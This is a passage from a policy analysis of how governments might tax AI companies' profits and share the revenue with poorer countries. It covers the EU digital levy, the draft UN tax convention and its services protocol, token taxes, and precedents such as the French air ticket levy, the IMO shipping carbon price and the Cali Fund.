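EU leaders discussed the budget on 26 and 27 November. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said afterwards that the DST had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). But the meeting ended early without a result, according to ZDFheute's *EU-Sondergipfel abgebrochen* (2026). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, left because he considered the budget too large. As of 5 December, the leaders had not yet held their December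 summit, where Costa hopes for a deal.

Even after a deal, the tax would require a directive, which would need unanimity too. The draft asks the EU institutions to work on one, with agreement in 2027 if possible. Member states would also have to approve the transfer of the revenue to the EU under their own constitutional rules, usually by a vote in parliament. The levy is at the first stage of traction (proposed), while the national taxes in France, Italy, Spain and Austria have been at the fourth (collecting money) for years.

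### Three estimates of the revenue

The published estimates range from €5 billion to €25 billion a year.

| Estimate | Who made or published it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| €5 billion a year | European Commission, as reported by Euronews; Rudl gives the same figure for Costa's plan | A 3% levy |
| €35 billion over seven years | Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group that campaigns against taxes | Costa's plan |
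| Up to €25 billion a year | Figures from Danuše Nerudová, a Czech member of the European Parliament | The Parliament's own proposal |

The first two figures agree, because €35 billion over seven years is €5 billion a year. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) notes that Costa's document gives no separate figure for the levy. The document says only that all the EU's own sources of revenue together could provide about €60 billion a year.

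France raises about €750 million from its tax at the same 3% rate. Its economy is about a sixth of the EU's, so a similar tax across the EU would raise roughly €4.5 billion. Online advertising has grown since 2024, so €5 billion is plausible and perhaps a little low for 2028.

Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually for next budget* (2026) gives the largest figure, but for a different tax. A 3% tax would raise €25 billion only if companies had €833 billion of taxable revenue in the EU, five times what the €5 billion estimate implies. The Parliament's version would therefore need a higher rate, a much wider range of services, or both. It would presumably meet more resistance from the United States.

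Even the €5 billion would not all be new money. France, Italy, Spain and Austria already collect more than €1.5 billion a year between them from digital services taxes. If the levy replaced those taxes, that part would only move from national treasuries to the EU.

### Whether the levy would cover AI

The draft levy appears to leave out the main products that AI developers sell. Someone who pays €20 a month for a chatbot is buying a service from the company that runs it, as is an airline that pays for access to a model to answer customers' questions. Neither payment is for advertising, putting users in touch with one another, or data about users.

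The Commission's 2018 proposal, which Costa's plan broadly follows, supports this reading. It exempted platforms whose main purpose is to supply digital content, which it defined to include computer programs, applications and text. The directive could change this, since "user data" in particular could mean several things. A developer that trains its models on customers' conversations in a sense profits from user data, but it doesn't sell the data, so there is no separate revenue to tax.

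Some AI income would fall inside the levy. OpenAI began to show adverts in ChatGPT in 2026, and revenue from adverts aimed at European users would count. The levy would also cover commissions from hotel bookings made with a chatbot's help and from marketplaces that developers run for other companies' AI tools. Google would pay the levy on adverts beside AI-written answers, as it would on any other advert.

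For the example company, everything depends on what it sells in the EU:

| What the company earns in the EU | Revenue subject to the levy | Levy at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Only subscriptions and paid model access | None | None |
| A tenth from adverts and commissions, the rest from subscriptions and model access | $2.5 billion | $75 million |
| Any mix, if the directive covered all AI services | $25 billion | $750 million |

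The levy would also miss most of today's AI profit, because neither chip sales nor cloud computing is on the list. It is aimed at the internet businesses of 2018, so it would raise money from large digital companies in general and be only loosely connected to AI rents.

Extending a digital services tax to AI subscriptions would be simple to draft but harder to justify. Subscribers mostly receive a service, so the argument about users' unpaid contributions is weaker. A government could instead argue that the world's writing and data made the models possible. That reason appealed most to participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogue. European businesses that buy AI would oppose the extension because developers might pass the tax on to them.

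### Where the money goes

Revenue from national DSTs goes to national treasuries, which spend it like any other tax revenue. Revenue from the EU levy would go into the EU budget. The Commission's plan for 2028 to 2034 set aside about a tenth of that budget for spending outside the EU, including in neighbouring countries. The levy is meant to reduce member states' contributions, so it would largely pay for spending that the EU would otherwise finance in another way. A tenth of the levy's €5 billion a year, or €500 million, should therefore not be counted as a gain for poorer countries.

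Poorer countries benefit only if they levy their own taxes on the companies, and several do. Nepal charges foreign companies 2% of their revenue from digital services, Uganda charges 5%, and Kenya replaced its 1.5% DST in December 2024 with a tax that works out at 3% of revenue. These taxes tend to cover more services than the European ones. Nepal's and Uganda's include cloud services, for example, and would probably apply to AI subscriptions. India's 2% levy would have applied too, but India abolished it before AI subscriptions earned much.

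If all lower-income countries taxed the example company's $10 billion of sales to them at 3%, they would collect $300 million a year. That is twice what Amount A would give them and half what they would get by taxing their share of the residual profit at 20%. At the 10% rate that Irwin and colleagues propose for a token tax, they would collect $1 billion. But a token tax is in effect a DST for AI, and the American government would have the same reasons to retaliate.

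The likely cost of retaliation is much higher for a poor country than for France. In the earlier example, a 3% tax on the $50 million that Ghana's residents pay would raise $1.5 million a year. If Ghana sold $1 billion of goods a year to the United States, an extra 10% tariff would cost importers up to $100 million, and they would buy less or demand lower prices from Ghanaian exporters. On these figures, even a 2% risk of one year's tariff would outweigh a year's revenue, so a government would need to be very confident that no tariff would follow.

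Some governments have already backed away from DSTs. In October 2025 Malaysia and Cambodia agreed not to impose DSTs that discriminate against American companies, in return for tariff concessions. Pakistan introduced a 5% tax on foreign digital sellers in July 2025 but suspended it within weeks, during its own talks with Washington. Nepal, Uganda and Kenya have kept their taxes, perhaps because the sums are too small for American companies to object to. In that case, the companies would object if AI made the sums large.

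Value added tax (VAT) is a less provocative way to tax the same sales. Many countries already require foreign companies to charge it on digital subscriptions. A VAT of 15% on Ghana's $50 million would raise up to $7.5 million, five times as much as the DST. The two taxes are economically similar because both take a percentage of what customers pay. But VAT applies to local and foreign sellers alike and has no threshold that singles out the largest companies, so the United States has much less basis for calling it discriminatory.

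VAT is less suited to capturing rent. AI companies commonly add it to their standard price, so customers pay at least some of it directly, and businesses can usually claim it back, which reduces the revenue. A country that wants part of a foreign company's profit still needs a DST or a tax on income. Several poorer countries acting together might be harder to punish than Ghana alone, especially if they relied on a common rule. This is one attraction of the protocol on cross-border services that governments are negotiating at the United Nations.

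## The United Nations tax convention

Governments are negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations that could let countries tax payments to foreign companies for online services, including AI, even when those companies have no local office. Developing countries have led the effort and have enough votes to adopt a text. The United States left the talks in 2025, so the treaty would not bind the country where most large AI companies are headquartered.

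### From the OECD to the UN

African governments wanted to move tax negotiations from the OECD to the UN because the OECD's members are home to most multinationals and had written most of the existing rules. The OECD's Inclusive Framework let other countries take part, but it works by consensus. In *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius 2026), Logan Wort, a former head of the African Tax Administration Forum, describes it as a body "where we had a seat and no vote". At the UN, every country has one vote, and developing countries are a large majority.

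In December 2022 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to a proposal from the African Group of 54 countries to begin discussing a UN tax agreement, but the next steps were more contentious.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: start work on a convention (General Assembly's economic committee) | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| August 2024: approve the terms of reference (drafting committee) | 110 | 8 | 44 |
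| November 2024: open negotiations (General Assembly's economic committee) | 125 | 9 | 46 |

The opponents in 2023 included the United States, Britain, Japan and every EU country. A year later the EU countries abstained, and the nine votes against came from Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. In February 2025, when delegates met to settle their procedures, the American delegation walked out and invited others to follow, but none did.

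The negotiating committee has three years and nine sessions to finish, according to Bajpai (2026) in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*. It is drafting a framework convention and two protocols. The convention would set general commitments and create a permanent decision-making body, and the protocols would set more detailed rules on cross-border services and tax disputes, respectively. EY expects all three texts to reach the General Assembly in September 2027 (*UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*, 2026). Countries would then have to ratify them, and could join the convention without joining the services protocol.

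Under Article 5, the convention's main commitment on companies, taxing rights should reflect each country's real economic contribution, including as a market, whether or not the company is physically present there. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for the convention, estimates in *UN tax convention* (2026) that taxing multinationals on this basis would raise another $500 billion a year. But the July 2026 draft of Article 5 requires governments only to "explore and pursue cooperative approaches". The services protocol would do more to help a country tax an AI company.

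### When a country could tax a foreign supplier

The July draft of the services protocol covers insurance premiums, "automated digital services" and fees for other services. A country could tax a payment for an automated digital service if the consumer lived there. If that test was inconclusive, the next tests would be based on where the end users are and where their data comes from. Ghana could therefore tax its residents' subscription payments to the example company, even though the company runs the service from the United States.

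The order of these tests matters when several countries have a claim. Suppose a German airline pays for an AI assistant that passengers in Ghana use. Germany can tax the payment and Ghana cannot if the airline is the consumer, but Ghana has a claim if the passengers are. The draft does not define "consumer", and the African Group has asked for a definition. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports broad support for avoiding overlapping claims but no agreement on which connection should come first.

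### Taxing payments or profits

The draft would let a country tax the gross payment, up to a maximum rate that negotiators have left blank. African governments prefer this method because officials can check payments without auditing a foreign company's accounts (Committee on Fiscal Studies, University of Nairobi, 2025). The committee (2026) later proposed a maximum of 5% for automated digital services. At that rate, lower-income countries would collect $500 million a year on the $10 billion they pay the example company, more than three times what Amount A would give them.

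The company could choose to pay tax on its profit instead. The draft describes the taxable amount as a "reasonable allocation" of profit that takes into account the country's share of revenue. If countries divided the profit solely in proportion to revenue, lower-income countries could tax $4 billion, a tenth of the company's $40 billion profit. At a 20% tax rate, they would collect $800 million.

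The UN's model tax treaty, which many developing countries use as a starting point in negotiations, has a narrower formula in its Article 12B. ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* explains that the formula multiplies local revenue by the company's profit margin and takes 30% of the result. For the example company, the taxable amount is $10 billion × 40% × 30%, or $1.2 billion, so a 20% tax would raise $240 million.

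| Method | Tax from the example company | Tax if the company makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of gross payments | $500 million | $500 million |
| 20% of profit, divided by revenue | $800 million | None |
| 20% of profit under the Article 12B formula | $240 million | None |

The company would choose whichever method cost it less, so it would never pay more than the gross tax. Lower-income countries would get $500 million if the alternative to the gross tax were a full share of the profit, and $240 million if it were the Article 12B formula. A developer losing money, as OpenAI is, would choose the profit method and pay nothing.

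A profitable company might also reduce its tax by rearranging its accounts, because the draft does not require countries to look at the profit of the whole multinational group. If the example company sold to lower-income countries through a subsidiary with a 2% margin, that subsidiary would report $200 million of profit on $10 billion of sales, and the tax would be only $40 million. ICTD notes that a company might also place a few employees in a country so that the country could tax only the profit attributable to them. Delegates from several sides agreed in August that the profit method needed more work.

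American companies object most strongly to the gross tax. In *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol* (2026), the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association, opposes the tax whatever the rate because, like a digital services tax, it could exceed a low-margin supplier's entire profit.

The Council also cites an Oxford Economics study, commissioned by the International Chamber of Commerce, which found that losses from lower trade, investment and growth would fully offset the revenue from a similar tax. José Antonio Ocampo, a former Colombian finance minister who supports international tax reform, said it was disappointing to see "such a flawed analysis" used to justify lobbying. Both sides have an interest in the result. The study is also a poor guide to AI subscriptions because it examined a tax on services in general.

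### Paid AI services

The July draft almost certainly covers chatbot subscriptions and paid access to AI models, although it doesn't name them. It defines automated digital services as those that a company provides over the internet or another electronic network with minimal human involvement. The definition comes from Article 12B, whose list of examples includes search engines, online advertising and cloud computing (UN DESA, 2023). In its *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026), the Tax Justice Network reads the list as illustrative, so an AI service would qualify if it met the general definition.

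The African Group wants to add AI to the list to remove any doubt about this. It would also change "minimal human involvement" to "no or minimal" involvement, so that a company could not argue that a fully autonomous system falls outside the definition. Russia also supports naming AI services.

Some AI income would be harder to tax. If a Ghanaian bank paid for a licence to run a model on its own servers, the company might call the payment a royalty, which the protocol is supposed to exclude. The National Foreign Trade Council points out that the current wording could still cover such a payment as an ordinary service fee. Users of a free chatbot pay nothing, and negotiators have not decided how to value the data those users supply instead.

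Chips are goods, so the protocol would not apply to NVIDIA's sales of them. It would cover what a Ghanaian company pays a foreign cloud provider to use those chips, but a gross tax on that payment would fall on the cloud provider and its customer and capture little of NVIDIA's rent.

### Digital services taxes and existing treaties

Under Amount A, countries would have had to abolish their digital services taxes. The draft protocol would let them keep these taxes, but the taxes would count towards the maximum rate. The supplier's home country would have to credit the supplier for the tax it paid abroad. Pinner (2026), in *Gov'ts Back UN Treaty's Services Protocol Covering DSTs*, reports that in February many governments supported covering these taxes in the protocol.

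Suppose the example company were British and earned $4 billion of profit on its sales to lower-income countries. Britain taxes company profits at 25%, so the company would owe $1 billion at home. If it had paid $500 million abroad, Britain would credit that amount and collect only the other $500 million. The company would pay the same total as before and would have no reason to raise prices, while the British Treasury would lose $500 million. If the company's margin were below 20%, a 5% gross tax would exceed the British tax on the same income, and the company would pay the difference.

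The protocol's effect will depend mostly on how it treats existing tax treaties, and the draft leaves that rule blank. According to ICTD, tax treaties cover 81% of the world's imports of services. The figure is 76% for lower-middle-income countries but 11% for low-income countries. If the protocol applied only where no treaty exists, it would change little for a country like India. A low-income country can already tax most of these payments under its own law, so a low maximum rate might reduce what it collects.

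European governments want each country to list the treaties that the protocol may change. This would leave a large loophole. Suppose an AI company sells to Ghana through a subsidiary in a European country whose treaty with Ghana prevents the tax. That country could join the protocol, leave the treaty off its list and keep protecting the company. The African Group wants the protocol to override such treaties. Ghana's delegate argued that little would remain of the protocol if its core rules were optional.

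Neither the draft convention nor the draft services protocol allows reservations, the statements by which a country exempts itself from part of a treaty. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, would permit reservations on rates and timetables but not on the main taxing rights. A ban stops countries from weakening the agreement through exemptions, but it may also discourage them from joining, as Malaysia and others warned.

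### What the August session settled

The divisions are clearest on gross taxation and existing treaties. Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of who said what in New York between 3 and 13 August, though it openly sides with the African Group.

| Participant | Taxing gross payments | Existing treaties |
|---|---|---|
| African Group | Supports it as the practical method for countries with few auditors | The protocol should override them |
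| EU countries | Several oppose it or prefer a tax on profit | The UN rules should complement them, and each country should choose which to change |
| Britain | Opposes it | Should remain in force alongside the convention |
| India | Accepts it, with a workable option to pay tax on profit | Governments should gradually bring them into line, with no opt-outs from the protocol's core rules |
| National Foreign Trade Council | Opposes it at any rate | Wants to see the missing rule before governments finish the protocol |

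India's position at the UN is firmer than its recent conduct. Its delegates objected to any rule that would make a country's right to tax depend on another country's consent, yet India had abolished its own digital taxes while negotiating with Washington. India also exports many services, so its companies would have to pay tax when other countries used the protocol.

Delegates broadly accepted that the protocol should cover digital services taxes and exclude VAT, although France and Spain worried that their courts classify their digital taxes as indirect taxes. They did not agree on a rate, the choice between gross and net taxation, or the treatment of existing treaties. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) called the session an important procedural gain for African negotiators but no breakthrough on substance.

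The official leading the work on services reminded delegates that a simple majority could decide if they failed to reach consensus. Belgium's delegate replied that countries in the minority would then have no reason to contribute, and a few European delegates stayed away for part of an afternoon. Developing countries can outvote Europe, but they cannot make European parliaments ratify the result, and a services protocol would achieve much less without the countries that export services.

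A revised draft of the convention appeared on 16 November, two weeks before the Nairobi session. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* found that the draft met some of governments' demands but left several of the most important questions open. In the first week, delegates were still arguing over whether governments should commit to taxing very rich people or only to exploring ways to do so. The session runs until 10 December, and by 5 December no agreement had been reported on the services protocol's rates or its effect on existing treaties. The protocol is therefore still a proposal, the first stage of traction.

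### Reaching American companies without the United States

A treaty without the United States could cover some payments to American AI companies, but poorer countries can already tax many of these. Whether a country can tax them depends largely on whether it has a tax treaty with the United States. In Africa only Egypt, Morocco, South Africa and Tunisia have one. Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria do not, so no tax treaty stops them from taxing what their residents pay directly to an American company.

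India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines have treaties with the United States, and a later agreement that the United States does not join cannot take away its rights under them. India's treaty lets it tax certain technical fees at up to 15%, but generally only when the supplier passes on technical knowledge that the customer can then use independently. An ordinary chatbot subscription does not do this. If countries with American treaties accounted for half of lower-income countries' payments to the example company, the 5% tax would raise $250 million instead of $500 million.

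The protocol would have more effect where an American company sells through a subsidiary in a country that has joined. If Ireland joined and accepted that the protocol overrode its treaties, payments to an American company's Irish subsidiary would become taxable. The company could sell directly from the United States instead, which would help it in India but not in Ghana.

A country can collect the tax without American cooperation. If a Ghanaian bank owed the example company $100,000 for access to a model, it could pay the company $95,000 and send $5,000 to the tax authority. But many contracts require the customer to cover the tax. The bank would then pay $105,263 in total, leaving the company $100,000 after the 5% tax. According to RegFollower, the UN's commentary on Article 12B warns that a high rate could raise prices for local consumers.

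The local bank that issued the customer's card could deduct the tax on a $20 subscription, since households cannot be expected to calculate it themselves. Ghana could also require the company to register and pay, as many countries already do for VAT. The company could respond by leaving. But if it made a profit of $20 million a year on $50 million of sales in Ghana, a 5% tax on sales would cost it $2.5 million, and it would still make $17.5 million by staying. It might leave anyway if it feared that larger countries would copy the tax.

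American companies would lose some protection because their government stayed out. The maximum rate and the credit would apply only to companies based in countries that joined. If the agreed limit were 5%, Ghana could charge a French AI company no more than that, but could charge an American one 10%. This might eventually persuade the United States to join, but in the meantime American officials could easily present the difference as discrimination.

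Another risk is that the protocol would treat digital services taxes as similar in economic effect to income taxes, which would weaken governments' argument that tax treaties do not forbid digital taxes. American negotiators could cite that wording to argue that a digital tax in India or France violates that country's treaty with the United States.

No UN agreement can prevent the United States from imposing tariffs. A common rule could still help, because it would apply to foreign suppliers of every nationality and the July draft has no revenue threshold that singles out the largest companies. Punishing one country would also look more arbitrary if a hundred used the same rule. But the members best able to retaliate against the United States are in Europe, and they are also the most reluctant to accept a strong protocol.

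### Token taxes

Countries could also tax AI use without waiting for a treaty. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the units of text that developers bill for. It is an AI-specific version of taxing a service where people use it. The user's location would determine which country collected the tax, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its data centre to Bermuda.

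The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax due. It would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard figure for that model. For example, if a typical request used 1,000 tokens and the developer reported 600, the developer would pay tax on 1,000. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the system from inside. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the problems in the first two steps.

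Much of this machinery may be unnecessary. A 10% tax on a $20 bill is $2 however many tokens the customer used, and bank records can confirm the payment. Token counts would mainly help establish where people used a service that a multinational bought centrally, as with the German airline. They would be essential if governments charged a fixed amount per token. But the same sentence often takes more tokens in Amharic than in English, so Ethiopians could then pay more tax for the same answer unless each language had its own rate.

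The proposal would also exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, to avoid taxing the same product repeatedly. The exemption makes economic sense but would lose a lot of revenue. If businesses made half of lower-income countries' payments to the example company, a 10% tax would raise $500 million instead of $1 billion.

An exemption for business use would make the token tax resemble VAT, which the United States has less reason to attack. However, Irwin and colleagues would also exempt companies below a revenue threshold, so the tax would fall mainly on large American and Chinese developers, as with a digital services tax. The UN protocol's exclusion for VAT covers only general consumption taxes, so the protocol would probably treat a tax on AI alone as a digital services tax and limit the rate for companies from member countries.

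Open models are the largest gap in the token tax. A company in Nairobi can download one and run it on its own servers without paying a developer for tokens. If the tax made paid services more expensive, more companies would switch to open models, which might be good for Kenya's technology industry but would reduce the tax's revenue. Irwin and colleagues suggest studying an international register of advanced chips as a way to find these companies. A reliable register would probably need help from NVIDIA and the American government, which would have little reason to help other countries tax American AI.

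## International levies and benefit-sharing funds outside AI

Governments have often tried to raise money for poorer countries by charging for activities that cross borders or use something no single country owns. Four attempts with very different legal designs are a tax on air tickets, a carbon price for ships, a fund that companies using genetic data pay into, and royalties on minerals from the deep seabed. Only the air ticket tax has sent large sums to poorer countries.

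| Mechanism | Who pays | Whose consent it needs | Money raised so far | Stage of traction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air ticket levy | Passengers | The government and parliament of each country that joins | Roughly €3 billion in France | Money reaching people in poorer countries |
| Shipping carbon price | Ships that miss emissions targets | Two-thirds of the treaty members that vote | None | Proposed |
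| Cali Fund | Companies that use genetic data | Each company | $7,085 by October 2026 | Collecting money, in theory |
| Seabed royalties | Mining companies | The members of the International Seabed Authority | No royalties | In force, but without a royalty rate |

### The air ticket levy

On 1 July 2006, France began adding a charge to tickets for flights from its airports. Economy passengers paid €1 on flights within Europe and €4 on longer ones, while business and first class passengers paid €10 and €40. According to Brookings (2016), the charge raised the existing aviation taxes on a European economy ticket by 26% and those on a first class ticket by 255%, though the amounts were small compared with the price of most trips.

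Most of the money went to Unitaid, an organisation that Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and Britain launched the same year to buy medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. By August 2012 the levy had provided €716 million for Unitaid, €125 million to repay a loan that had paid for vaccines, and €60 million for the Global Fund, which fights the same three diseases. These figures come from the Leading Group (2023), a network of governments that promotes such levies.

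France could introduce the levy without a treaty because any country may tax departures from its own airports. The levy was also hard to avoid, since saving €4 would not justify a trip from Paris to Brussels to catch a flight. Passengers who only changed planes in France were exempt, so airlines had little reason to move their connecting flights elsewhere. The United States opposed the levy, as Dawn reported at the time, but had no vote on it. American airlines could not easily complain of discrimination, because Air France's passengers paid the same amount.

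The levy spread less widely than its supporters had hoped. In 2006, fourteen countries pledged to take part. The Leading Group names eight besides France that introduced a ticket levy for development: Cameroon, Chile, the Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. Brazil instead pays Unitaid an amount from its budget based on what a levy would have raised, and Norway contributes part of the revenue from a carbon tax.

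*Treatment Plan Takes Off* (Godoy, 2006) reports that French officials hoped the levy would eventually raise €1 billion a year. In its early years it raised between €162 million and €175 million a year, and Unitaid celebrated when the total passed €1 billion after about six years. At that pace, the total would have reached about €3 billion by the end of 2024, less the revenue France lost when the pandemic grounded flights.

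### What happened to the earmark

To earmark a tax is to reserve its revenue by law for a particular purpose. Stamp Out Poverty, a campaign group, calls earmarking taxes for climate and development "both possible and popular". The French levy is good evidence that it is possible, since the earmark lasted more than 18 years, through four presidents, a financial crisis and a pandemic. Britain, by contrast, wrote its target for aid into law in 2015 and met it for only six years, up to 2020.

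But the French parliament capped the amount reserved for development at €210 million a year, and anything above that went into the general budget. In 2025 it ended the earmark, so all the revenue now goes into the general budget and parliament votes on the development fund's money each year. That spring the government also raised the tax from about €7.50 to €40 for an economy passenger on the longest flights, to help reduce its deficit. An AI levy that raised a lot of money would run the same risk of losing its earmark, because a finance minister would be more likely to take an interest in it.

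### A coalition for premium flights

France, Kenya and Barbados set up the Global Solidarity Levies Task Force in 2023 to find new sources of money for climate and development. In June 2025 it launched a coalition to tax business-class, first-class and private flights. Global Citizen, a campaign group, lists nine supporters: Benin, Djibouti, France, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan and Spain. Under the proposal described by Travel News, members would introduce a levy on premium passengers or increase the one they already had.

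IATA (2025), the airlines' trade association, objected that a competitive industry does not earn excessive profits. It noted that the task force had cited an estimate of €78 billion a year in revenue, more than the combined annual profit of the world's airlines. Passengers would therefore have to pay most of such a tax. The objection would be much weaker coming from NVIDIA, whose operating profit was about two-thirds of its revenue in its latest quarter.

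A more immediate problem is that only France and Spain, of the nine members, have many premium passengers. The United States, Britain, Germany and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. Members can also keep some of the money. CAN Europe (2025), a network of climate groups, describes the plan as directing "all or part" of the revenue to climate resilience and fair transitions. ATAG (2025), an aviation industry body, notes that the initiative was not part of the official negotiations at that year's UN climate summit. This makes it easier to start but means that no country is obliged to join.

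### The shipping carbon price

A carbon price for ships could raise far more than a tax on air tickets. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. It would set two limits, one stricter than the other, on a large ship's emissions per unit of energy used, and tighten both over time. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the weaker one.

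Suppose a ship would emit 30,000 tonnes a year using ordinary fuel, and the two limits require cuts of 4% and 17%. If it made no cuts, it would owe $380 on each of the first 1,200 tonnes and $100 on each of the next 3,900. The total is $846,000, or about $28 per tonne emitted. Outside estimates put initial revenue from all ships at roughly $10 billion a year.

The money would go into a fund run through the IMO. Part of it would help developing countries cut shipping emissions and cope with the costs of the change, and part would reward ships using very clean fuels. Pacific island states had wanted a flat levy on all emissions, which would have raised much more.

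The framework would not need ratification by the US Senate, the requirement that stopped Amount A. It would amend an existing treaty on pollution from ships, and two-thirds of the treaty members that vote can adopt an amendment. The amendment then takes effect automatically unless a third of all members, or members with half of the world's shipping tonnage, object. If the United States opted out, other countries could still apply the rules to American ships in their ports.

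In April 2025 the draft passed by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes that session and the October one, when members were supposed to adopt the draft, as highly contentious. By October, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the United States was threatening countries that supported the framework with trade and port restrictions, visa limits for ships' crews and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then called for a vote to adjourn the meeting for a year, which needed only a simple majority. India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed* reports that 57 countries voted in favour and 49 against. Greece and Cyprus were among those that abstained, although the EU supported the framework.

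Those 49 countries were only 46% of the countries that voted for or against, so the framework would probably have failed if members had voted on adopting it that day. Some of the governments that chose to wait may still have supported a carbon price in principle. The United States could sway them without changing their views on shipping emissions, by convincing them that a yes vote would hurt their interests.

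The framework survived two rounds of talks in 2026. According to gCaptain, it was still the only agreed basis for negotiation in May, and *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) found it largely intact in September. A working group in November ended without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations argued that the pollution treaty does not allow any compulsory payments.

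The committee's session ended on 4 December without a vote on adoption. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes this to a handful of countries and notes that most members backed the main design, including the fund. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that forcing one could have made the rules harder to carry out later. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead.

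Members did agree on the outline of a weaker replacement, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a company could meet its obligations by investing in clean shipping projects, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would then go to commercially attractive projects and that small island states would "be the last to benefit". Ships would now start complying in January 2030 at the earliest.

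A smaller group of countries can charge ships without the IMO. Since 2024 the EU has made shipping companies buy permits for emissions on voyages to and from its ports. It could do this because ships need European ports, much as airlines need French airports. But most of the revenue goes to European governments, with no fixed share for poorer countries.

### The Cali Fund

The closest parallel to a voluntary AI levy is the Cali Fund, which governments created in November 2024 at a UN biodiversity summit in Cali, Colombia. It covers digital sequence information, the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes that researchers publish in free online databases. A Swiss company that collects a frog in Brazil may need permission and have to share its profits. If the company instead downloads the frog's genetic sequence and uses it to develop a medicine, it often owes nothing. AI developers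 have similarly made commercial products from text that people worldwide put online.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) sets out how much companies that benefit from genetic data "should" contribute each year: 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. This applies to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities, where appropriate. Companies that contribute receive a certificate that they have paid their fair share for the year.

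Many African and Latin American governments wanted binding payments. Earlier drafts used "will" and "shall", but the final text uses "should" (Dwyer, 2025, *‘Cali Fund’ for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation*). The decision invites governments to encourage their companies to pay, and no government is known to have passed a law to do so. The United States, home to the drug companies that could contribute the most, never joined the biodiversity convention and so has no formal role in the fund.

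The Cali Fund received $7,085 in its first 20 months, to October 2026. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists the contributors as Prozomix ($5,000), E-BIOM ($1,085) and TierraViva AI ($1,000). Two other companies had pledged $3,571 between them.

| Estimate of annual revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2024 analysis for the Convention on Biological Diversity | $1 billion to $10 billion |
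| Makowska-Curran, if every eligible company paid | $3.6 billion |
| Makowska-Curran, with "realistic voluntary uptake" | $0.9 billion |

*From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran) gives the last two estimates, using data on 21,690 companies in 100 countries. When the paper appeared in June 2026, the fund had been open for more than a year. Actual receipts were less than a thousandth of 1% of $0.9 billion, so it is hard to see why that figure counts as realistic.

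Companies have given several reasons for not paying. A company that pays while its competitors don't is at a disadvantage, and nobody can make them join. A contributor may also have to pay twice, because the certificate does not bind national authorities. The law firm Covington (2025) warns that contributors may still face penalties under national laws. British officials invited the drug company AstraZeneca to be a "frontrunner", and according to Dwyer it replied that it was still working out its position. At the suggested rates, AstraZeneca would owe between £41 million and £66 million a year.

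Some of the resistance is less about practical details than about precedent. Dwyer quotes Siva Thambisetty, a legal scholar who took part in the negotiations, as saying that industry bodies "don't want unhappy precedents to be set". Sherrington and Healy (2026) found in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* that the drug industry's international federation had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund. The federation says companies have doubts about the fund's design, which is also plausible. But the British drug companies' trade association told the government that it was important for payment to stay voluntary, so a clearer certificate alone would probably not raise much money.

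At the next biodiversity summit, in October 2026, countries approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the same suggested rates and proposed a working group to develop the fund further before the 2028 summit. It would also let the fund's steering committee begin payments early if contributions reached $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the present pace.

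### The same rates for AI companies

The decision does not specify when a company should use profit or revenue, so a company would presumably choose whichever cost less. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10% of revenue, and paying on revenue is cheaper above that margin. The table shows both amounts for the example company over a year and for three real companies over the quarter discussed earlier, with operating profit as the profit figure.

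| Company | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue | Lower amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example company, one year | $400 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| NVIDIA, one quarter | $775 million | $116 million | $116 million |
| Anthropic, one quarter | None | $17 million | None |
| OpenAI, one quarter | None | $10 million | None |

The choice greatly favours companies that earn large rents. The example company would pay 0.25% of its profit, while a company with a 5% margin would pay the full 1%. A voluntary AI fund meant to share rents would do better to request the higher of the two amounts, but the companies that would owe the most would then be even less likely to join.

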